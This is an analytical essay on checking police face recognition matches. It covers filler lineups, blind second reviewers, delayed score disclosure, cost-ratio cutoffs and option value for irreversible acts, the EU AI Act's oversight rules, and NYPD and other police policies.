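Fillers may make professionals more cautious. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* tested 43 experienced examiners, who could answer "inconclusive", an option the students didn't have. With evidence lineups, the examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers. They rarely made errors, but the fillers exposed a few that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

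A newer proposal by Guyll and Madon would keep the error check without making each comparison harder. A go-between would give the examiner two separate pairs of prints, one from the case and one whose answer is known, without saying which is which. The paper on the 2025 experiments describes this idea as promising, but it had not been tested when the paper was written. A police force could similarly slip searches with known answers into a face reviewer's ordinary work.

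### Fillers for faces

Yuen's thesis tested the filler-control method on faces. Its results depend on how often an innocent suspect would be picked from a lineup without the culprit. Yuen had to estimate this rate because no one in the six-person lineup was designated as the suspect.

| What students saw | Culprit picked when present | Innocent suspect picked when culprit absent | Suspect picks that were correct |
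|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 83% | 20% | 82% |
| Six photographs, if all were equally plausible | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| Six photographs, if the suspect was one of the plausible ones | 65% | 23% | 74% |

The second row divides the wrong picks equally among the six faces. In practice they clustered on a few, as if each lineup had only about three plausible members, even though researchers had built the lineups to be fair. The third row accounts for this clustering, and there, picks of the suspect were less reliable from lineups with fillers than from single photographs. The third row is also closer to a police search, because the software chooses the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit.

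Fillers therefore need to resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. Yuen reports Wells's suggestion to run the probe through a face recognition system in another part of the country and use the people it returns as fillers. Police would still have to confirm that these people were innocent, because the culprit may have travelled. They would also need a gallery of similar size, since a smaller one would tend to produce less convincing lookalikes.

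Such close fillers might make true matches harder to find, since *Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups* suggests that witnesses discriminate best when fillers share only the suspect's basic features. It may be worth accepting the loss of some true matches when a face search found the suspect.

The *rule-out procedure* can recover some of the information lost by adding fillers. After making a choice, the reviewer states how confident she is that each of the other people is not the culprit. Even if she picks a filler, police then learn how strongly she rejects the suspect. In Yuen's experiment, the area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for single photographs, 0.79 for lineups and 0.83 for lineups with this extra step.

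Police can't use fillers in the original search, when they don't yet have a suspect, but they could use them when a second reviewer checks the first reviewer's choice. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* found that using fillers at this stage also reduced wrong fingerprint matches and took less work than using them throughout.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer

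IDEMIA (2025), a face recognition company, describes a World Economic Forum procedure in which two more experts review a possible match blind. Investigators learn of the match only if all three experts agree.

Suppose each expert accepts 83 per cent of true matches and 20 per cent of false ones, as Yuen's students did with single photographs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept only 0.8 per cent of the false matches. The likelihood ratio of a match would rise from about 4 for one expert to about 71 for three. But all three would also accept only 57 per cent of the true matches, down from 83 per cent for one expert.

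Some innocent people look so much like the culprit that they will fool almost everyone. If one false candidate in ten resembles the culprit this closely, and the average error rate is still 20 per cent, three experts will unanimously accept about 10 per cent of the false matches, instead of the 0.8 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Adding more reviewers would hardly reduce that 10 per cent.

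A second reviewer who receives just one pair of faces can guess that the first reviewer thinks they match, even without seeing that reviewer's name or notes. Sending the whole candidate list in a new order, or mixing the pair with others that the first reviewer rejected, would hide the first reviewer's opinion better.

Kovera describes an experiment in which picks of the suspect were twice as diagnostic of guilt when the person running the lineup didn't know who the suspect was. Administrators who did know influenced witnesses, but didn't report putting more pressure on them than the other administrators did. In Williams's case, the lead detective knew which photograph showed Williams and stayed in the room during the seven minutes the guard took to choose it.

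The choice of second reviewer matters too. In *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong*, Fitzgerald (2026) cites figures from Heyer and colleagues showing that professionals who made more than 50 comparisons a day had an error rate of 10 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for those who made ten or fewer and 19 per cent for novices. Practice may not be the cause, because better reviewers may get more of the work. Even so, approval from a manager who rarely compares faces may add little.

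### One face at a time

A reviewer who sees every candidate at once may choose the one who looks most like the culprit. Software could instead show each candidate alone beside the probe and ask for a decision before showing the next. For witnesses, recent evidence slightly favours showing all the faces together, but this may not apply to a reviewer, who can look at the probe instead of relying on memory.

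Yuen's students discriminated better with single photographs than with six, but they never judged a series of candidates for the same crime. In a series, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance grows with each innocent candidate. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 20 per cent of innocent candidates and her errors are independent, she has an 83 per cent chance of accepting at least one of eight. She should therefore judge every candidate before making a final choice, and require a closer resemblance than she would for a single suspect.

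### Judge first, record, then reveal

Forensic scientists have developed a broader version of the rule that witnesses should state their confidence before hearing any feedback. A group of them discussed how to keep expectations from influencing DNA analysis at a meeting in Washington in December 2007. Their statement, *Sequential Unmasking*, argues that analysts should interpret the DNA from the crime before they see a suspect's profile, so that the profile doesn't affect their interpretation.

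*Linear sequential unmasking*, which Dror and others set out in 2015, extends this to fingerprints and other comparisons. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime and records a judgement before seeing the suspect's sample, then records any later change to that judgement.

*Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* gives a reason for this order. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked fingerprint examiners whether marks were good enough to compare, showing the marks either alone or beside another print. Examiners were more inclined to accept a mark, even a highly unsuitable one, when they saw it beside a print that didn't match. A face reviewer might likewise decide that a blurred still is usable because the candidate's photograph seems to fill in the missing detail.

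For a face search, the procedure could work as follows.

1. The reviewer looks at the probe alone and records whether it is good enough to use and which features are visible.
2. The reviewer compares it with the candidates, in random order and without scores, and records a decision and a level of confidence.
3. The software reveals the scores, the original ranking and the threshold.
4. The reviewer may change the decision, but the first answer stays on file with the reason for the change.

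### Should the reviewer see the score at all?

Some fingerprint specialists want to keep scores out of the examiner's judgement. SWGFAST, a US working group on fingerprint standards, states in its *Position Statement on the Role of AFIS Ranks and Scores* (2011) that the ranks and scores from a database search have "no role" in an examiner's conclusions. The fingerprint service that Gibb and Riemen describe may also shuffle the list. In a draft standard for facial comparison, OSAC, a US forensic standards body, allows shuffled lists and asks examiners to record each candidate's rank if the list was not shuffled.

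The objection to withholding scores from reviewers is that a good score is valuable evidence. Dvornychenko and Quinn argue in *Exploring the Methodology and Utility of Standardized Latent Fingerprint Matcher Scoring* that a standardised score makes candidate lists easier to evaluate and reduces the expert's workload. In the National Physical Laboratory's test on good photographs, the scores alone separated every correct top candidate from every wrong one, so a reviewer without them could at best have equalled the machine.

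SWGFAST's main reason was that ordinary scores could not "currently" be treated as a measure of probability. That is a good reason to ignore an uncalibrated score, but a weaker reason to ignore one that a laboratory has converted into a likelihood ratio using suitable photographs.

Delayed disclosure is a reasonable compromise because it keeps both the score and an independent human judgement. Suppose the odds that a candidate is the culprit are 1 to 10 before the comparison, and his score has a likelihood ratio of 20. The odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If a reviewer who hasn't seen the score also declares a match, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. If she saw the score first and just followed it, the probability would stay at 67 per cent. The true benefit is probably smaller than in this example, because people and software make some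 of the same errors.

Delaying the machine's score doesn't guarantee a better final decision. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people answered before they saw the machine's answer, and their final answers were still much less accurate than the machine's. Some reviewers may also defend an answer because they have already written it down. Researchers still need to compare early and delayed scores on realistic candidate lists. In the meantime, a police force that keeps reviewers' first answers can measure each reviewer's accuracy and statistically combine the reviewer's judgement with the machine's.

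Shuffling could leave a true match near the bottom of a long list, but police can reduce this risk by having the software drop everyone who scores below a threshold before it shuffles the list. With only a few candidates left, the reviewer would be likely to look at all of them carefully, and the order would matter less.

### Where the comparison with lineups fails

Unlike a witness, an algorithm can be tested on millions of pairs of photographs for which the laboratory knows the correct answers. *Next Generation Identification system* (Tom, Knorr and Davis, 2022) describes similar testing by the FBI's fingerprint units, which ran internal studies of their search algorithm to decide how to use it in casework. Fillers are therefore less necessary for measuring the software's errors than for measuring the reviewer's.

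Tests on other photographs may be a poor guide to how the machine performs on one dark, blurred still. Police could run that still through a gallery that can't contain the culprit and see how high strangers score. If the best stranger in a gallery of the same size scores 0.47, a suspect's score of 0.48 is weak evidence of a match. This would use Wells's idea for finding fillers to check the machine instead of the reviewer, but it would need testing before police relied on it.

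Lineups also work best when police suspect someone for reasons other than his appearance. Fitzgerald illustrates this with Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. There was no reason to expect Mayfield to look like the man who had left the print, so a witness who had seen that man could have helped expose the error. A witness is a much weaker check on a face search, so the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, in draft guidance that Fitzgerald summarises, tells police not to rely on an eyewitness identification alone to support a face match.

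Finally, two reviewers who use the same system share its errors, even if police keep them apart. For example, neither can identify the culprit if the system leaves him off its candidate list.

An edited photograph can mislead both reviewers in the same way. NIST (2026) describes a search in which an original CCTV image returned the right person with a low score. After software enlarged and sharpened the image, changing the apparent shape of the mouth, the search no longer returned him. NIST also warns that generative AI can cause the wrong people to match with high scores. A second reviewer should therefore start from the original image and, where possible, run it through a different company's algorithm. Two algorithms may still return the same lookalike, so their agreement does not replace evidence of where the person was.

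## How sure must a decision-maker be before an act that cannot be undone?

Suppose an investigator has followed all these safeguards and ends up with a 90 per cent probability that he has the right man. Whether that justifies an arrest depends on how bad it would be to arrest an innocent man compared with leaving a guilty one free.

### Deriving the cutoff

Let p be the posterior probability that the suspect is guilty. Let A be the cost of acting against an innocent person and H the cost of wrongly holding back when the person is guilty. Correct decisions cost nothing in this simple version. Acting is a mistake only if the suspect is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Holding back is a mistake only if he is guilty, so its expected cost is p × H. Acting is the better choice when

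(1 − p) × A < p × H

which rearranges to

p > A ÷ (A + H)

If a wrongful arrest is 10 times as bad as failing to arrest a culprit, the cutoff for making an arrest is 10 / 11, or about 91 per cent. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to either. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his remark is treated as a ratio of harms, it gives the same cutoff, though he was thinking of punishment rather than arrest.

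The p in this formula is the probability of guilt, but a face match is evidence only of identity. Jason Vernau was the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the suspect is the man in a video, and a 90 per cent chance that the man in the video is the thief, the probability of guilt is about 89 per cent, which is below the cutoff.

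### What a check is worth

Suppose the man is 90 per cent likely to be the right one, and that arresting the wrong man counts as a loss of 10 and dropping the case against the right one as a loss of 1. Arresting him has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Dropping the case has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so dropping it is slightly better by this formula. But an investigator can usually find out more first. If a check always reveals the truth, and its time and effort count as a loss of 0.1, he will make the right decision with a total loss of only 0.1.

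Real checks are less reliable. Suppose this one gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the man is guilty or innocent. If it points to guilt, the probability that he is guilty rises to 99 per cent and the investigator should arrest him. If it points to innocence, the probability falls to 50 per cent and the investigator should not. Across all such cases, he will arrest an innocent man 1 per cent of the time and let a guilty one go 9 per cent of the time. The expected loss is 0.29, made up of 0.1 for wrongful arrests, 0.09 for guilty men let go and 0.1 for the check.

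The suspect may also disappear in the meantime. In the table, an escape counts as being as bad as wrongly holding back if he is guilty, and as harmless if he is innocent.

| Choice when the probability of guilt is 90% | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Arrest now | 1.00 |
| Drop the case | 0.90 |
| Conclusive check first | 0.10 |
| Check that is right 90% of the time | 0.29 |
| Conclusive check, 20% chance of escape | 0.28 |
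| Check that is right 90% of the time, 20% chance of escape | 0.43 |

Even the worst of these checks has less than half the expected cost of dropping the case. But a check that mostly repeats the original evidence can be worse than none. Suppose a detective compares the two faces himself and says "yes" to 95 per cent of guilty suspects and 80 per cent of innocent lookalikes. His "yes" raises the probability only from 90 to 91.4 per cent, just enough to trigger an arrest. The expected cost with this check is about 0.95, so the investigator should drop the case rather than rely on it.

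A decision-maker must also be surer before acting at once if a reliable check is available at little loss. If a conclusive check carries a loss of 0.1 and there is no risk of escape, an immediate arrest is best only when the probability is above 99 per cent. Between 10 and 99 per cent, the investigator should check first. The cutoff of 91 per cent applies only when there is nothing useful left to find out.

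The balance changes when wrongly holding back does as much harm as wrongly acting. Suppose an air-defence crew is 90 per cent sure that a track is an incoming missile, and that either mistake would mean a loss of 10. Firing has an expected loss of 1.0 and holding fire 9.0. If a conclusive check adds a loss of 0.1, it is worth waiting for only if a real missile would have less than a 10 per cent chance of striking before the check is finished.

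### Option value

Economists faced this problem when they studied choices such as whether to dam a valley. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that keeping an irreversible choice open has a value of its own, which they called *quasi-option value* or *option value*. According to the OECD, this value exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

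Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the idea with two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now or leave it. If she leaves it, she learns what development and preservation are worth before she decides again. If she develops it, she can't reverse the decision. Let B(0) and B(1) be the later benefits of preserving and developing the land. The option value is

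E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

where E is the expected value. In the first term, the planner learns the benefits and then picks the better use. In the second, she picks whichever use looks better on average before she learns anything. The first term is never smaller than the second, because she can always ignore what she learns.

For example, suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability. The valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who ignores the chance to learn will build. If she waits to learn the valley's value, she will build half the time and preserve the valley half the time, for an average of (10 + 18) / 2 = 14. The option value is 4, and she should wait unless the delay would lose more than that. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts", himself included, used the averages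 instead.

In the arrest example, the option value of a conclusive check is 0.9, because the check removes the entire expected loss of the better immediate choice. This value does not depend on the investigator being risk-averse, since Fisher's result holds for a risk-neutral planner.

Fisher adds that postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The investigation of Robert Dillon stood still for six months before the detective applied for a warrant, apparently with no new evidence, so the delay had no value for Dillon or the police.

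In the land model, only development is irreversible, but waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a violent man attacks again while police check his alibi. Option value favours the choice that leaves more room for correction, which is usually, but not always, holding back.

### One match, several possible acts

The same match can justify one act and not another. The cost ratios in the table below are invented. The last column gives the likelihood ratio needed to reach each cutoff if the odds before the comparison were 1 to 100, as for a hotel guest who was one of 101 possible attackers.

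| Act | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly holding back | Cutoff | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | A quarter | 20% | 25 |
| Search of a home | The same | 50% | 100 |
| Arrest | 10 times | 91% | 1,000 |
| Lethal strike on someone who poses no immediate threat | 1,000 times | 99.9% | 100,000 |

The hotel match had a likelihood ratio of 200, which made it 67 per cent likely to be correct. Given the harm each kind of mistake would do, police could interview the guest and search his home but not arrest him.

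No single threshold would suit all four acts. If the software declared a match only at a likelihood ratio of 1,000, it would not report this guest to police, although the guest is twice as likely to be guilty as innocent. If it declared a match at 25, it would report "match" both for this guest and for people with only a 20 per cent chance of guilt. A threshold that suited the hotel would also be far too low for a large database. In the earlier search of a million faces, each entry began with odds of about 1 to 2 million, so an arrest would require a likelihood ratio of 20 million.

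The lower steps also help check the higher ones. An officer who visits a suspect can see his height and build and ask where he was. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face search in a public lewdness case and held him for two days. Williams said the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A visit before the arrest could have revealed the difference.

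The cutoff depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on whether the act can be undone. Firing at what looks like an incoming missile cannot be undone, but holding fire could kill the crew. If those two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is only 50 per cent. Where the cutoff is 99.9 per cent, police or soldiers could hardly ever show that they had reached it. Even 3,000 correct matches in a row would give only about 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below one in 1,000, and nobody has a record like that for dark, blurred images.

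### Who decides what a mistake costs?

An officer, a victim and a suspect would put different numbers into the formula. The officer may face criticism for letting a violent man go, but a wrongful arrest mostly harms somebody else, such as Angela Lipps, who lost her home, her car and her dog. If the officer who wants the arrest also chooses the ratio between the two harms, he can justify almost any decision, so a legislature, court or oversight body should set at least a rough ratio in advance. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, which could soon do this in Britain.

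The ratio doesn't have to be exact. If a wrongful arrest is 5 times as bad as a missed arrest, the cutoff is 83 per cent, and if it is 50 times as bad, the cutoff is 98 per cent. The hotel guest, at 67 per cent, falls below both cutoffs. People who disagree about the ratio don't need to settle it first if they would all make the same decision.

### Can rights be traded against costs?

Many people would reject the whole calculation. One objection is that it adds up harms to different people, so enough public benefit could outweigh an innocent person's right to be left alone. Giving more weight to the harm of a wrongful arrest makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

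A related objection is that the kind of evidence matters, as well as the probability. The legal scholar Charles Nesson (1979) imagined 25 prisoners in a yard, of whom 24 kill a guard while one hides. A distant witness can't tell them apart, so the evidence against the one who hid is the same as the evidence against the others. The probability that a prisoner picked at random took part is 96 per cent, well above 91, yet most people would not convict him.

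A face match is better evidence than this, because it at least concerns the suspect's own face. But a search of a million faces will usually find a close lookalike even if the culprit isn't in the gallery, so such a match has some of the same weakness. Evidence that would probably look different if the man were innocent, such as the location of his phone, addresses the objection more directly.

Legal standards don't follow the formula either. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court said probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had found cocaine in a car with three men and arrested all three when none admitted owning it. The court upheld the arrest of one of them. If exactly one man had owned the drugs, the average probability of guilt would have been one in three. At that probability, the formula would support an arrest only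 if a wrongful arrest were at most half as bad as a missed one. The court did not endorse the one-in-three figure, because it thought all three men might have been involved. But the case suggests that an arrest can be lawful at a probability far below 91 per cent.

The law can be stricter than the formula. The judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case held that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest, and made no exception for a very high probability. This rule makes sense even if the only aim is to minimize the harm from mistakes, because the stated probability may be wrong. Unlike a higher number from the same system, a second kind of evidence protects the suspect against a mislabelled photograph or a badly calibrated score.

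The formula therefore works best as a minimum. If the probability is below the cutoff, the officer has a good reason not to act. If it is above, he still needs legal authority and the right kind of evidence.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems. A provider must supply such a system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because when researchers explained to American officers how base rates affect identifications, the officers' choices did not change.

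The Act adds a stronger duty for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown face. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But this duty does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match is most likely to lead to someone losing their liberty in those fields, so the value of this safeguard will depend heavily on how readily governments use the exception.

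These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) left Article 14 unchanged but moved the start date for this class of system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore start using a system in November 2027 and continue for more than two and a half years before the two-person duty applied.

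### Police policies and the military standard

New York's police already require more reviewers than the EU will require. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a trained investigator compares the candidate's face with the probe image, other investigators review the choice, and a supervisor gives final approval. Even then, the result is only a lead and cannot by itself justify a stop, an arrest or a search warrant.

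The policy also states that New York police have never arrested anyone solely because of a face recognition result. The Legal Aid Society, which represented Williams, has counted seven wrongful arrests involving the technology in five years. Both statements could be true, because a witness who picks the software's candidate from a photo lineup supplies other evidence, even if it is weak. In November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation found gaps in the force's training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition, according to The Chief.

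The Dublin Police Department (2026), in Ohio, bars officers from putting a candidate in a lineup, or treating him as identified, until they have "independent and reliable evidence" besides the face match. An officer must find something like a phone record or a vehicle before a witness sees the candidate's photograph. Police will probably lose some cases in which the witness was the only other source of evidence.

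Military rules focus on how certain the soldier is. The card summarising the rules of engagement for US ground forces invading Iraq in 2003 required "positive identification" before firing, which it defined as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target. It gave no percentage and did not require a second source. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

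The "everything feasible" standard resembles the argument from option value, since it requires more checking when there is time. But "reasonable certainty" leaves each soldier to decide how much doubt is reasonable, and he could easily defer to a symbol on a screen that shows no uncertainty. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement.

### Does a second reviewer add evidence?

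A second reviewer's signature adds little if that reviewer relies on what the first one saw. The EU requires separate verification, but the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It suggests that an automatic log of their separate checks could be enough. Neither this passage nor Article 14 explicitly requires the reviewers to work blind. Under a policy hosted by the Kentucky League of Cities, the second examiner receives the images only once the first has reason to believe they match.

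A reviewer's acceptance of a match can be much weaker evidence if she relies on the score. Suppose the score and the other evidence make it 50 per cent likely that the candidate is the culprit. A reviewer who judges only the faces accepts 83 per cent of true matches and 20 per cent of false ones, like the students in Yuen's experiment with single photographs. Her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 4. If she instead sees a high score and, half the time, accepts the match for that reason alone, she will accept 91.5 per cent of true matches and 60 per cent of false ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

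| Who accepted the match | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| One reviewer who had not seen the score | 81% |
| Two reviewers who had seen neither the score nor each other's answer | 95% |
| Two reviewers, the second of whom follows the first half the time | 86% |
| Two reviewers who both saw the score and follow it half the time | 70% |

Only the second row passes the 91 per cent cutoff. Two reviewers who saw the score provide weaker support than one who did not, because the 50 per cent starting point already includes the score. The share of half is invented, and real reviewers may be more independent than that, or less. They may also both be fooled by the same lookalike, which would lower the figure in the second row as well.

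Unlike an acceptance, a rejection is as informative from a reviewer who tends to follow the score as from a blind reviewer. The reviewer who tends to follow the score rejects a match only when she has judged the faces for herself, so her rejections are rarer. She rejects 8.5 per cent of true matches and 40 per cent of false ones, while the blind reviewer rejects 17 and 80 per cent. Both pairs give a likelihood ratio of about 0.21. If one blind reviewer accepts a match and the second reviewer rejects it, the probability that the match is true drops from 81 to 47 per cent, which is too low for a search in the table of acts above.

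New York's policy sensibly directs the supervisor to have staff keep investigating when reviewers disagree. But if the supervisor later approves the candidate, the report sent to the detective need not mention the disagreement. The policy lists the probe image and a warning about probable cause among the report's contents, but not any disagreement among reviewers.
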